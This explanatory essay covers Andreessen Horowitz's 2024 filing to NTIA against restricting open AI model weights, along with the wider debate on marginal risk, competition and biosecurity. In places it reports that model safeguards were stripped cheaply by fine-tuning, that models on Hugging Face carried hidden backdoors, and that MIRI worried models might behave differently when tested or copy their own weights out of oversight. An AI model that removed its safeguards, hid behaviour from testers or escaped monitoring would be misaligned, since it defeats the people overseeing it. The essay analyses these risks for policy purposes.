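# Andreessen Horowitz's 2024 filing to NTIA against restricting open model weights

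## What NTIA asked in 2024, and why

In early 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Department of Commerce, asked the public whether the government should limit the release of powerful AI models that anyone can download. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) replied that these models should not be treated more strictly than models companies keep on their own servers, and warned that some calls for stricter treatment came from companies that wanted protection from competition. Biosecurity researchers and AI-safety groups argued for controls on the most dangerous models. In a July report to the president, NTIA recommended monitoring the models but not restricting them for the time being.

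NTIA could not have imposed restrictions on its own. It advises the president on telecommunications and information policy, including AI, as the governance scholar Susan Aaronson explains in *Talking to a Brick Wall* (2025). US agencies often issue a request for comment, a public call for written views, before making a binding rule, but this one led only to a report. The libertarian think tank Reason Foundation wrote in *AI model openness is a question for the market, not regulators* (2024), a version of its own comment, that NTIA "is not a policymaking body".

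### Weights, and what follows from publishing them

An AI model of this kind takes an input, such as a typed question, and computes an output using a very large set of stored numbers called weights. During training, the developer runs the model on an enormous number of examples, and the training procedure gradually adjusts the weights until the outputs meet the developer's objective. The trained weights hold what the model has learned, and anyone with a copy can run or alter the model.

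The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private and offers the model through a website or an API (application programming interface), which other software uses to send requests and receive answers. OpenAI offers ChatGPT this way. The developer of an open-weight model lets the public download the weights, as Meta did with Llama 2, but may still withhold the training data. Other arrangements fall in between, such as structured access, in which a developer might give the weights only to vetted researchers.

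Much of the dispute concerns fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on new data. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) estimates that training the Llama 2 models from scratch cost around $6 million at the cloud-computing rates of the time. Someone who downloads one of these models can fine-tune it with far less money, computing power and skill than the original training took.

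The *Background* chapter of NTIA's July 2024 report names three consequences of publishing weights. The first is that anyone can customise the model in ways the developer never planned. A user might teach it a language that the training data neglected, or remove its safeguards, meaning its trained tendency to refuse dangerous requests, and pass the altered copy on. The U.S. Department of Commerce acknowledged both possibilities in the press release that launched the request. Safeguards on closed models can also be bypassed. People get round refusals with cleverly worded prompts, and researchers have removed safeguards through the fine-tuning services that some closed developers sell. NTIA knew this and still judged that open-weight models have significantly fewer safeguards overall.

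Publishing the weights also means that, at least by default, the developer can no longer watch for misuse or cut off accounts, as a company running a closed model can.

Finally, people can run the model on their own or rented machines, so a hospital or bank can use it without sending confidential records to the developer. The same privacy also protects people who want to misuse the model.

Release is also irreversible. A hosting site can take the files down, but copies already on other people's computers stay there and can spread. The French company Mistral AI published its Mixtral 8x7B model through BitTorrent, which lets users share pieces of a file directly with one another, so no single party can stop the distribution. Restricting who may download a model offers limited protection. Meta did this with its first LLaMA model, and the weights leaked online in March 2023. NTIA saw a partial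 exception for the largest and most heavily used models, which tend to run in commercial data centres, where a legal demand to take a model down is more likely to work than it is against a file on a laptop.

### The executive order

The request for comment began with section 4.6 of *Executive Order 14110*, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023 and his successor later revoked. Biden gave the Secretary of Commerce, acting through the head of NTIA and in consultation with the Secretary of State, 270 days, or until late July 2024, to consult the public and send him a report with policy recommendations. *Executive Order 14110* cites both "substantial benefits to innovation" from openly published weights and "substantial security risks, such as the removal of safeguards within the model". Commerce was to ask about the dangers of fine-tuning, the benefits for research, including AI safety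 research, and voluntary, regulatory and international ways of managing both.

The mandate covered only what the order calls a dual-use foundation model. To count as one, a model must meet all of these conditions:

- its training used broad data, generally with self-supervision, in which a model learns from raw material without human labels;
- it contains at least tens of billions of parameters (a model's weights are parameters, so this is a measure of size);
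- it is applicable across a wide range of contexts;
- it performs at a high level, or someone could easily modify it to do so, on tasks that pose a serious risk to security, national economic security, or national public health or safety.

The order gives three examples of such danger. A model might substantially lower the barrier for non-experts to design, make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It might also enable powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, or evade human control or oversight through deception. A model meets the definition even if its developer has added safeguards against these uses. That provision matters a good deal for open-weight models, because the government should not classify a model based on safeguards that users can remove.

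The size condition is harder to defend. In *Risks and Benefits of Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, another chapter of the July report, NTIA conceded that many highly capable open-weight models have fewer than 10 billion parameters and so fell outside its study. It added that better training methods let newer small models match older large ones, so a fixed threshold leaves out a growing number of capable models. The drafters of the order seem to have seen part of the problem. Section 4.2, which required companies to report on the development of large models, set the general threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations used in training, but set one a thousand times lower, 10<sup>23</sup>, for models trained primarily on biological sequence data. The definition that governed NTIA's report made no such allowance.

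### The request for comment

NTIA published its request in the Federal Register (2024), the US government's official journal, on 26 February 2024 and asked for answers by 27 March. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) complained that this was too little time. Respondents had a month to answer nine numbered questions, which Aaronson counts as some 52 with sub-questions included.

Some of NTIA's questions concerned definitions, such as whether weights become "widely available" when 10,000 entities hold them, when a million do, or only when they are openly published. Others concerned control, such as whether anyone can recover weights that have already spread, and whether hosting sites should refuse models that fail a safety standard. NTIA also asked about competition, the licence terms under which developers publish weights, and the role the government should play in "supporting or restricting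 the availability of foundation model weights". Although the order confined the report to large models, the agency invited views on smaller ones too.

In one sub-question, NTIA asked how far open-weight models trail closed ones. The answer matters for policy because, if a dangerous capability usually appears first in a closed model, a government has until an open-weight model matches it to prepare. The Center for AI Policy, a non-profit, put the gap at about a year and a half. Stability AI, which publishes open-weight models, said an open-weight rival followed OpenAI's GPT-3.5 by about eight months, compared with roughly 28 months for an earlier pair of models. Meta replied that nobody could give a general estimate.

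### Marginal risk

NTIA also asked how the risks of published weights compare with those of closed models, and with those of other software and information resources. These comparisons make up marginal risk, which became the central idea in the debate. Stanford HAI's *Request for Comment on Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), written by twenty-one researchers, many of them at Stanford and Princeton, opens with this idea. It defines the marginal risk of open-weight models as how much they increase risk relative to closed models or to existing technologies like search engines.

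Suppose an open-weight chatbot gives a user accurate information about a virus that could cause a pandemic. Whether releasing the chatbot made anyone less safe depends on what the user could have learned from Wikipedia, a web search or a closed chatbot. If the information was already available there, the marginal risk of that answer is close to zero. If the open-weight model explains a step the user could not have worked out otherwise, the marginal risk is the danger that explanation adds.

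Kapoor and colleagues, whose paper supplied the framework for the comment, break the comparison into six steps. An analyst first names the threat and the likely attackers, then describes the risk that exists without open-weight models and the existing defences. The analyst then presents evidence of added risk, estimates how easily society could defend against it, and states the assumptions behind the analysis.

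The paper's worked example of a serious marginal risk is fake sexual imagery of real people. People had long made such images with Photoshop, and a bot on the messaging service Telegram had already produced more than 100,000 of them using older techniques. Open-weight image generators made the problem worse because a user can fine-tune one to depict a particular person and share the result with people who have no technical skill. The paper cites several real cases of harm. It also argues that it is too late to contain the underlying models, many of which run on a phone or a laptop, and recommends targeting the fine-tuned versions and the images. As of early 2024, it rated the marginal risk from automated discovery of software flaws as low, on the assumption that defenders would keep better access to the best tools than attackers.

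When the same group reviewed seven published studies of misuse, one for each type of harm, only the study of AI-generated child sexual abuse material made a complete case for added risk. The other six skipped steps, which leaves the size of the risk unknown, though Kapoor and colleagues say it does not make those studies wrong. Much then depends on who bears the burden of proof. The Stanford and Princeton researchers told NTIA that substantive requirements for developers should wait for substantial evidence, which puts the burden on those who want restrictions. Several of the paper's 25 authors worked for organisations that publish or host open-weight models, including Meta and Hugging Face, though they wrote in a personal capacity. Support for the framework extended well beyond such organisations. NTIA quotes seventeen commenters in favour of a marginal-risk approach, including the Johns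 Hopkins Center for Health Security, which wanted more caution about biological risks.

NTIA adopted the idea of marginal risk and made it stricter. In its report, a risk counts as marginal only if it is greater for open-weight models than for closed ones, greater than for non-AI technologies and models outside the order's definition, and greater than what already-published weights make possible. The last test makes sense for a government deciding whether to block a future release, since it cannot recall earlier ones, but a series of releases could each add little risk to the one before and together add a great deal. The test against models outside the definition, read strictly, also excludes the best-documented harm, because the image generators behind it mostly have far fewer than the tens of billions of parameters the definition requires. NTIA said that the existence of one unsafe model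 is no reason to publish another. It also admitted that evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might arrive only after the dangerous model was already out.

### Who answered

NTIA (2024) announced on 5 April that it had received 332 written comments. Aaronson removed duplicates and sorted the remaining 326. Individuals sent 241 of them, about three quarters, and 81 of those people gave no full name. Firms sent 30, think tanks and research groups 25, non-profits 17 and trade associations nine.

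Most commenters favoured openness, though many of them also described risks. For *Open-Source AI has Overwhelming Support*, an article in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, the policy writer Dean Ball gave the comments to two AI models, which estimated that roughly 80 per cent broadly supported open models. His own impression was nearer 70 per cent. These figures are rough, since Ball favours openness, had filed a comment himself and did not check the estimates by hand, but Aaronson's reading also suggests that most commenters favoured openness. Ball wrote that support for banning or severely restricting open models came almost entirely from non-profits concerned with AI safety.

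The comments don't measure public opinion. Aaronson found that most commenters had a direct stake in the outcome and that very few were ordinary consumers. She compares the comments with a 2023 YouGov poll of 1,128 people for the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, in which 23 per cent supported "open sourcing powerful AI models" and 47 per cent opposed it. The question first summarised both sides' arguments, including the claim that bad actors could use such models to build biological weapons, which may have influenced some answers. Still, the comments and the poll differ too much for anyone to cite the comments as a popular mandate. Aaronson also faults NTIA for barely referring to the comments in its final report. That seems too harsh, because the agency quotes dozens of passages from them in its endnotes, but it never tallied the views or explained how it had weighed them.

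The organisations took a range of positions. The Open Source Initiative, a non-profit that promotes open-source software, summarised several dozen of their comments in *Compelling responses to NTIA’s AI Open Model Weights RFC*. Databricks, a data and AI company, wanted open weights allowed even for the most advanced models. The Future Society, a non-profit, asked for risk categories and thresholds with required safeguards, but worried that overly restrictive policy would concentrate the market. Partnership on AI wanted safeguards for both open and closed models, in proportion to the risk. Ball found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the leading developers of closed models, did not support restrictions on open ones, although OpenAI told NTIA that keeping its own weights private had let it study and fix problems after release. In its summary to NTIA, a16z accused unnamed companies of seeking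 protection from competition, and these three were the obvious candidates.

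## Andreessen Horowitz's case against restrictions

Andreessen Horowitz filed its comment under its legal name, AH Capital Management, L.L.C. Besides warning about companies seeking protection from competition, the firm told NTIA to be wary of generalised claims about the risks of open models, according to the Open Source Initiative. It added that open models promote innovation, lower barriers to entry, protect against bias and draw on the expertise of the wider AI community. NTIA's full July 2024 report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, quotes two passages of the filing in its endnotes, one on competition and one on the danger of relying on too few models.

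### Competition

Andreessen Horowitz argued that open models increase competition because they "do not restrict the use of AI to gatekeeper companies". Training GPT-4 cost OpenAI around $100 million, according to NTIA's endnotes, and Meta planned to own 350,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips by the end of 2024, which would cost $7 billion at $20,000 each. A startup can't afford that. If every capable model is closed, it has to rent one from a company that sets the price, can change the terms and may sell a competing product. If a developer publishes its model's weights, the startup can avoid the cost of training and spend its money on fine-tuning the model for, say, insurance claims.

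A ban on publishing weights would therefore hurt the startup even if it applied only to Meta. A more familiar complaint about regulation is the cost of compliance, which neither of the quoted passages mentions. Suppose a government requires a $1 million safety review before anyone releases a model. The review would add 1 per cent to the cost of a model like GPT-4, but a developer who spent $10,000 fine-tuning a downloaded model would pay a hundred times as much for the review as for the fine-tuning. In August 2024 a16z (2024) made a broad complaint of this kind about SB 1047, a California bill on AI safety, telling Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, that it would hinder innovation and investment and create "unnecessary and arbitrary obstacles" for a competitive industry. Legislators can address much of this complaint by exempting small developers, but an exemption wouldn't give a startup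 access to a model that nobody may publish, so the argument from lost access is harder to answer.

IBM, Intel, Uber and Engine, a group that lobbies for startups, made similar points to NTIA about the cost of entry. So did the research organisation RAND, but it said that whether open models keep the market competitive depends on how well they perform next to closed ones and how much they cost to adapt and run. The Stanford and Princeton researchers expected open weights to increase competition among companies that build on models, but not among suppliers of computing power and specialised chips, where a few firms dominate. The American Civil Liberties Union and two other groups added that a startup may still need a large cloud company to run its model at scale, and that a cloud company with its own models could make outside models harder or more expensive to use. NTIA also worried that openness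 can make a market look more competitive than it is.

Free models may also reduce the incentive to build new ones. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University, pointed out that customers who switch to open models stop paying the developers of closed ones, who may then invest less in research. Nobody had measured the size of this effect in 2024, and it would have to be large to outweigh the gains to users of the free models.

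The other passage that NTIA quotes concerns resilience. If thousands of companies build on the same few closed models, a flaw or a break-in at one developer affects all its customers at once. The filing describes this as an algorithmic monoculture, which the computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan analysed in 2020, and warns of "systemic risk". This is an argument for having many different models, since companies that all fine-tune the same open-weight model also inherit the same flaws, and when the developer fixes one, the copies they have already downloaded do not change. Unlike a customer of a closed model, though, a company with its own copy can keep using it if the developer goes bankrupt or withdraws the product.

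### Outside scrutiny and the black box

The filing's claim about bias relies on outsiders being able to examine a model and correct it. Google gave NTIA the example of researchers who found a way to reduce gender bias in BERT, a language model whose weights Google had published. IBM argued that safety tests are "severely limited" in their effectiveness when testers lack the weights. But RAND and the risk researcher Anthony Barrett told NTIA that structured access could deliver many of the same benefits. If they are right, the need for scrutiny is a stronger reason to give the weights to researchers than to give them to everybody.

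In 2023 a16z had gone much further, in evidence to a House of Lords inquiry in Britain and in a published letter to President Biden, whose signatories included Andreessen, Horowitz, Meta's chief AI scientist Yann LeCun and the programmer John Carmack. Both documents falsely claimed that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved" the problem of AI models being black boxes, meaning that people cannot follow how a model arrives at its output. When critics raised this the following year, Carmack said that he had not proofread the letter, and both he and Martin Casado, a partner at a16z, conceded that the claim was wrong.

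The error matters because supporters of open weights rely heavily on the comparison with open-source software. A programmer can find a bug by reading source code, but someone who downloads a model gets billions of numbers and has to run experiments to find out what the model will do. Having the weights allows better experiments, because a researcher can measure and alter what happens inside the model, but the model still can't be read like source code. The error doesn't affect the competition argument, which doesn't depend on anyone understanding the models.

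### The firm's interest, and its rivals'

a16z earns its money from companies of the kind it was defending. In a16z's *Accelerating the American Scientific Enterprise Through Innovation and Openness* (2025), a response to a later request for views on science policy, the firm describes itself as a leading investor in startups and open-source AI developers. Restrictions on open weights would probably reduce the value of some of those investments. That is a good reason to check the firm's facts, and to discount them where nobody else can check them. It doesn't refute the argument, because whether a startup can afford to train its own model has nothing to do with who points it out.

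The same goes for the companies that a16z accused. A business that sells access to a closed model has a motive to exaggerate the dangers of a free rival, so NTIA was right to want evidence. But that motive has no bearing on whether a particular model could help someone build a weapon. Even where a16z's suspicion is justified, it doesn't apply to the many warnings NTIA received from biosecurity researchers and non-profits with no model to sell.

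Three weeks before NTIA's request appeared, Ben Horowitz told Axios (2024) that parts of Biden's executive order, including its approach to open-source software, were "stunningly obviously regulatory capture". Regulatory capture occurs when an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. His charge is hard to reconcile with what the largest companies then told NTIA about open weights. Meta said that the broad availability of American open models served the national interest. IBM wanted the government to preserve open innovation. Google praised open models for helping organisations of all sizes compete, though it also warned of deepfakes and malicious services. Microsoft asked for policies that would foster open-source AI while addressing its risks, and later in 2024 issued a joint statement on AI policy with a16z.

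Restrictions on open weights would have cost Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta some business, but each company's interests depended on what it sold. Microsoft had invested heavily in OpenAI, but like Amazon and Google, it also rents out computers on which customers run other developers' models. When Reuters asked in 2023 why Microsoft would offer Meta's Llama 2, which might make OpenAI less valuable, a spokesperson said that a choice of models would help Microsoft remain "the go-to cloud platform for AI work". Meta gave Llama 2 away to most users but charged the largest cloud companies for it.

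Restrictions would most clearly have benefited companies that earn most of their money by selling access to closed models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Google had interests on both sides, since it publishes some open-weight models but keeps Gemini, its main competitor to ChatGPT, closed. When NTIA decided against restrictions, Axios (2024) listed Google and OpenAI as the losers. So a16z had a point about who stood to gain, but those companies would have gained whether or not they had lobbied. Its suggestion that they were behind the calls for restrictions is much less well supported.

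### The letter of July 2026

The question of whether to restrict open model weights came back in July 2026, when the Chinese startup Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3, an open-weight model that it said rivalled the best from OpenAI and Anthropic. Shepard (2026) reported in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi* that the release rattled investors and that policymakers in Washington raised the possibility of a crackdown on Chinese AI technology. A week after the release, a group of companies published an open letter against restrictions. The letter doesn't mention China or Moonshot.

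Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the first version of the letter, had 25 signatories, including a16z, Microsoft, Meta, IBM and the startup accelerator Y Combinator. Much of it restates the 2024 filing. The signatories argue that open weights let startups build on advanced models without training one, and that reliance on a few closed models creates "single points of failure". They are more open about the dangers than the Open Source Initiative's summary of the filing, granting that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" because the developer loses control of them and altered versions are hard to trace. They ask the government to avoid "premature restrictions" and to help startups and researchers get computing power.

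By August the list in Microsoft's copy of the letter had grown to include Amazon, Google and OpenAI. In *Open letters about AI development*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) counted 235 companies. Many of them had a commercial interest. Shepard notes, for example, that wider use of open models would help Nvidia sell more chips.

Anthropic did not sign the letter. Three days after the letter's date, it published its own position, in which chief executive Dario Amodei said the company "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He warned that people could misuse models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, and that authoritarian governments might build more powerful models than the United States. He also called for a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation". Distillation means training one model on another's outputs, which lets a developer copy some of a rival's abilities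 without repeating all of its work. The letter defends distillation as a normal technique and calls for narrower legal remedies for unlawful copying. TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta* reports that OpenAI signed while the White House was accusing China of stealing from Anthropic.

By August 2026, OpenAI and Google had signed a letter opposing early restrictions, and Anthropic had denied ever wanting a ban. These public positions did not fit a16z's picture of closed developers pushing for restrictions to protect themselves, although signing a letter commits a company to little, and OpenAI still made most of its money from closed models when it signed. The commercial conflict had moved to distillation, where strict rules would obviously benefit Anthropic and hurt developers who learn from its models.

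### What startups use

In 2024 the evidence that startups benefited from open models was mostly testimony. Y Combinator, which funds many startups, told NTIA that a growing number of them used open models. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a non-profit, roughly estimated that "tens or hundreds of thousands of businesses" were adapting open models to their own needs.

The best-known later figure comes from an a16z essay arguing for American leadership in open-source AI. The firm wrote that 80 per cent of developers who build with open-source tools use Chinese ones. This figure calls for some caution because a16z was using it to argue for a policy that would help its investments. It also leaves out developers who build only on closed models, so it doesn't show what fraction of startups use open models. Anjney Midha, an a16z partner, had made the same general point at a conference in October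 2025, when he said that China was dominating open-source AI. According to Nolan (2025), in *Open-source AI is ‘China’s game right now’*, he thought this raised geopolitical and competitive concerns.

If the figure is even roughly right, it supports one part of the 2024 argument, that developers want weights they can download and will take them from whoever offers them. Shepard also reports that Chinese open models typically trail the best American closed ones but cost less, as one would expect if open weights put pressure on incumbents.

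It also changes what a restriction would do. In 2024 a16z could argue that limits on open weights would leave American startups dependent on a few American companies. By 2026 a limit on American developers alone would have left those startups with Chinese models instead, and done little to stop anyone from getting capable weights. To prevent that, a government would have to stop Americans from using foreign weights too, a much bigger undertaking than the one NTIA had asked about. None of these figures shows that startups using open models survive longer or take more business from large firms, which is what the competition argument predicts.

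### Defence and attack in cybersecurity

Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) does not claim that open weights help security research in the Open Source Initiative's summary of its filing or in the passages NTIA quotes, but others did. RAND wrote that more people examining a model would find vulnerabilities its developers had missed. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect US government networks and critical infrastructure, told NTIA that responsibly developed open models would probably be less prone to harm and misuse, on the whole, than models the public cannot audit. The agency's argument was about harms that the people running a model don't want, such as a security hole in a model at a power company. Auditing will not stop an attacker who runs a model in order to do damage.

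NTIA's endnotes contain early cases of both use and misuse. Researchers had built a small language model, SecurityBERT, to detect attacks on internet-connected devices. The security company CrowdStrike reported that criminals had used Llama 2 to help design a tool for stealing employees' login details. JFrog, another security company, found models on the hosting site Hugging Face that concealed a backdoor, so downloading a model could expose the user to attack. CrowdStrike was among the first 25 signatories of the 2026 letter, so it evidently did not conclude that open weights should be banned.

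At the time, the most striking demonstrations of AI hacking involved closed models. Fang and colleagues showed in February 2024 that some of these models could break into websites without human help. In January 2024, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had judged that AI would mostly help already capable attackers in the near term, but that this might change as more sophisticated models spread.

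The filing's arguments have since spread. The 2026 letter argues that because attackers use advanced AI, defenders need comparably capable models to detect and simulate attacks. This is plausible, especially for defenders who have to keep their records private. However, the letter gives no figures on how often open models have stopped attacks or helped with them, and defenders could also get strong models from closed developers, who can check their customers' identities. The argument is strongest for defenders whom closed developers would refuse, overcharge or fail to reach.

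A model published for defenders is also available to attackers, who can remove its safeguards cheaply. In *BadLlama*, a 2023 paper that NTIA cites, Gade and colleagues removed the safeguards from a version of Llama 2 for less than $200 while keeping the model's performance.

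## The case for limiting the release of some models

The case for limiting release begins with the fact that a developer can't take weights back once people start misusing them. This makes it matter much more that safeguards are cheap to remove. A society can recover from most harms caused by a mistaken release and do better next time. But if a model could help someone start a pandemic, there might be no clear proof of the danger until the pandemic had begun.

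Wrongly withholding a model is easier to undo than wrongly releasing one, because the developer can still publish it a year later. The delay still hurts the startups and researchers who would have used the model, so the argument for withholding it needs some reason to think the danger is real. The size of the possible harm isn't enough, since people can imagine a catastrophe from almost any technology.

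The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley group that works on the risks of smarter-than-human AI, also argued in its *NTIA AI Open Model Weights RFC* (2024) that testing a model before release can't settle whether it is safe to publish. People keep finding ways to get more out of a finished model, through better prompts, fine-tuning or software that lets it use tools. A model could therefore pass thorough testing and still become dangerous two years after its release.

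MIRI told NTIA that current models were probably too weak to cause a catastrophe. It disagreed with supporters of openness mostly about later models, and about what a developer should have to show before publishing one.

### What each group wanted to restrict

MIRI proposed the strictest rule, under which developers would publish weights only if they could be confident that the model wouldn't cause significant harm. Evaluators, including some from outside the company, would first try to get dangerous help from the model using every feasible enhancement, and the weights would stay private if they succeeded. But MIRI also wrote that no existing method can rule out a dangerous capability, that some models may behave differently when they detect a test, and that fine-tuning would probably undo any assurance a test gave. If all of that is right, no powerful model could pass. The rule would amount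 to a ban on open weights above some level of capability until testing improves, and MIRI didn't specify that level.

MIRI was partly concerned about loss of control, since a future model might copy its own weights to a computer that nobody is monitoring. It thought that large developers might eventually learn to prevent this, but that smaller or less careful groups running a published model would be less likely to. It conceded that outside researchers learn a lot from open weights, and saw this as a reason to make current models more open. For more capable models, it suggested that the government promote limited research access.

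MIRI accepted the executive order's threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations for deciding which developers should share safety information, but expected it to go out of date. It estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a model that took 10<sup>26</sup> operations in early 2024 would take about an eighth as many two years later, well below the threshold. MIRI wanted a regulator with the power to lower the threshold quickly, using forecasts.

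The Center for AI Policy's *NTIA Comment on Foundation Models With Open Weights* (2024) recommended improving methods for predicting when highly capable AI might arrive, and preventing the weights of high-risk models from becoming widely available. The second recommendation depends on the first, because a government can block a release only if it anticipates the capability. The group's summary gives no threshold for "high-risk" and doesn't mention licensing, though the group published draft legislation in April 2024 that would have required permits for the most advanced systems.

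Its estimate that open models trailed closed ones by a year and a half came from comparing scores on standard tests. MIRI got roughly two years by counting from GPT-3.5, which it dated to March 2022, to Mixtral 8x7B in December 2023. Stability AI's eight-month estimate ends with Llama 2, which Meta released in July 2023, so it must start around November 2022, when OpenAI launched ChatGPT. The different starting dates account for more than half of the difference between those two estimates. Withers's *Response to NTIA Request for Comment* (2024), written for the think tank CNAS, suggested that rising costs and greater secrecy might lengthen the lag.

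NTIA quotes a comment from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, on definitions rather than licensing. In the quoted passage, the institute says that models their developers call open give different amounts of access, with different benefits and risks. Its *Response to Request for Information* (2024), sent to the National Institute of Standards and Technology a month before its NTIA comment, recommended guidance on "open" models.

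OpenAI (2024), which had a commercial interest in the outcome, said that developers of models costing hundreds of millions of dollars or more should assess the risk of catastrophe before release and reduce it if it is high, whether or not they plan to publish the weights. For an open-weight release, the assessment should include fine-tuning the model as a malicious user might. OpenAI would exempt cheaper models, because the assessment could take up a substantial part of a small developer's budget. GPT-4, OpenAI's own best model, cost about $100 million and might have been exempt.

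OpenAI also gave the most concrete example of what a developer gives up by publishing a model's weights. Working with Microsoft, it had found hackers linked to several governments using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in cyber operations, and had disrupted their activities. It told NTIA that it could not have done this if the hackers had been running the models on their own hardware. The example shows that monitoring can catch capable attackers, but not how much harm OpenAI prevented. The hackers could still have switched to an open-weight model, although in early 2024 it would have been a weaker one.

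Anthony Barrett, the risk researcher who favoured structured access, proposed a staged release. A developer would first offer the model through a controlled service and publish the weights only after enough time had passed without substantial harm. OpenAI had done something similar in 2019 with GPT-2, an early language model, releasing larger versions in stages and publishing the full weights when it saw no significant misuse. Such a trial shows how people use a model while its safeguards are on and its developer is watching, but it is a weaker guide to how they will use an altered copy.

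### Evo and the limits of leaving things out

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Response to NTIA RFC on Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) proposed far narrower limits. The Center wanted the government to concentrate on two capabilities: making it substantially easier to bring back a virus that could start a pandemic and now exists only in laboratories or no longer exists, and to create a new or enhanced agent that could start one.

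The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's main example was Evo, a biological design tool that generates DNA, RNA and proteins. Evo's developers published the weights but, for safety, excluded all viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes humans, other animals and plants, from the training data. Less than a month after the release, someone had fine-tuned Evo on data about the protein shells of adeno-associated viruses, which infect humans. The Center concluded that when weights are public, a developer's decision to leave out a dangerous capability is "far from final".

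The example shows that an outsider can quickly add a category of data that the developers had deliberately excluded, but it is weak evidence of danger. Adeno-associated viruses are not known to cause disease, and medical researchers use them to carry genes into patients' cells, so the example doesn't show that the altered model could design anything harmful. The Center knew of no published study of how much tools like Evo would help someone make a weapon. With 7 billion parameters, Evo was also too small to meet the executive order's definition, although the Center expected such tools to grow.

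Fine-tuning of this kind is often useful. The Center itself cited BioMistral, an open-weight model that researchers trained further on medical papers and reported to be better than other open medical models. It also said that vaccine developers may need design tools with dangerous capabilities. It therefore suggested mandatory limits only where the risks of open access exceed the benefits, and it accepted the marginal-risk test that supporters of openness had proposed.

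For the worst cases, the Center suggested preparing export controls, which cover technical information as well as goods and can apply to information that people share inside the United States. In a few disputed cases the government has used them to stop people publishing software, and the Center thought the Department of Commerce could conceivably do the same with the weights of a dangerous model. It didn't ask for such controls in 2024, but wanted NTIA to work out which capabilities would justify them, how to keep them narrow, and whether people could get an equally dangerous model from a source outside US control. That last question had become more pressing by 2026, when Chinese developers were publishing strong open-weight models.

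### Information is only one barrier

The usual reply is that an attacker who knows how to make a weapon still needs materials, equipment and the practical skill that laboratory workers gain by repeating a procedure many times. A chatbot that explains a method clearly may therefore leave its user unable to carry it out. GitHub, which hosts software and some AI models, told NTIA that the available evidence of marginal risk did not justify government restrictions.

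The best-known test at the time was RAND's *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (2024). Mouton, Lucas and Guest asked small teams to play attackers planning a biological attack. Some teams had only the internet, while others also had one of two language models. They had seven weeks, with up to 80 hours per person, and experts then judged how workable the plans were. Plans from the teams with a language model were not significantly better. The study measured only planning, so it couldn't show whether any of the teams could have done the laboratory work.

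In January 2024, OpenAI published a larger experiment with GPT-4. It randomly assigned 50 biology experts and 50 students to use either the internet alone or the internet with GPT-4. The experts assigned GPT-4 got a version that did not refuse dangerous questions. On a ten-point scale, access to GPT-4 raised the accuracy of the experts' answers by 0.88 on average and the students' by 0.25, but neither difference was statistically significant. OpenAI told NTIA that the study had found "no significant marginal risk". The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security pointed out that the experts with GPT-4 had scored higher for accuracy on all five parts of the planning task, and thought later models might give real help. Both descriptions are accurate, but an experiment with 50 people in each category can easily miss a modest effect, so the result is stronger evidence against a large benefit than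 against a small one.

The Center gave other reasons not to rely on these results. None of the studies had measured how much a model trained specifically on virology, or a language model used with a biological design tool, would help an attacker. Researchers at MIT had fine-tuned a version of Llama 2 to answer virology questions it would otherwise refuse, but had not compared its help with that of an internet search. The Center also expected the practical barriers to fall, because machines were doing a growing share of laboratory work and researchers could already rent some of these machines remotely.

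Andreessen Horowitz was right that the evidence was thin, so the remaining dispute was over who bears the burden of proof. The Center sensibly proposed planning for a restriction in the meantime and stating in advance what would trigger it. This avoids both waiting for a disaster and restricting useful models based on a guess.

OpenAI instead wanted the government to use the time to strengthen defences outside the models. It expected the capabilities of the leading models to spread widely whatever any one company did. Companies that make DNA to order could screen requests better, and health agencies could get better at spotting new outbreaks. If a developer found that its model posed a severe risk, it could warn the people responsible for those defences before a wide release. Stronger defences would help against attackers using any model, or none, but they take time to build.

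### What later experiments found

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), from the research organisation Active Site, tested the claim about practical skill directly. In a randomised trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted a series of tasks related to work with viruses. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use leading language models. Only 5.2 per cent of the language-model group completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of the internet group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The language-model group did better on four of the five individual tasks, though none of those differences was significant either. Pooling the results, the researchers estimated that access to a model made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean that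 access made success less likely, to 2.62.

Work at a computer gave a very different result. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave novices difficult biology problems that required no laboratory. Novices with language models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they outscored experts on three of the four tests for which expert scores were available. Together, the two studies support the old reply that knowledge is only part of the problem, but they also show that acquiring the knowledge has become much easier. Neither study shows how much the considerably stronger models of late 2026 would help in the laboratory.

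Zhang and colleagues also found that about nine in ten participants had little trouble getting sensitive information from the models despite the models' safeguards. This weakens the case for singling out open weights for restriction, since a closed model adds little protection if its safeguards rarely work. The finding is also a reason to improve those safeguards, which the developer of a closed model can do after release.

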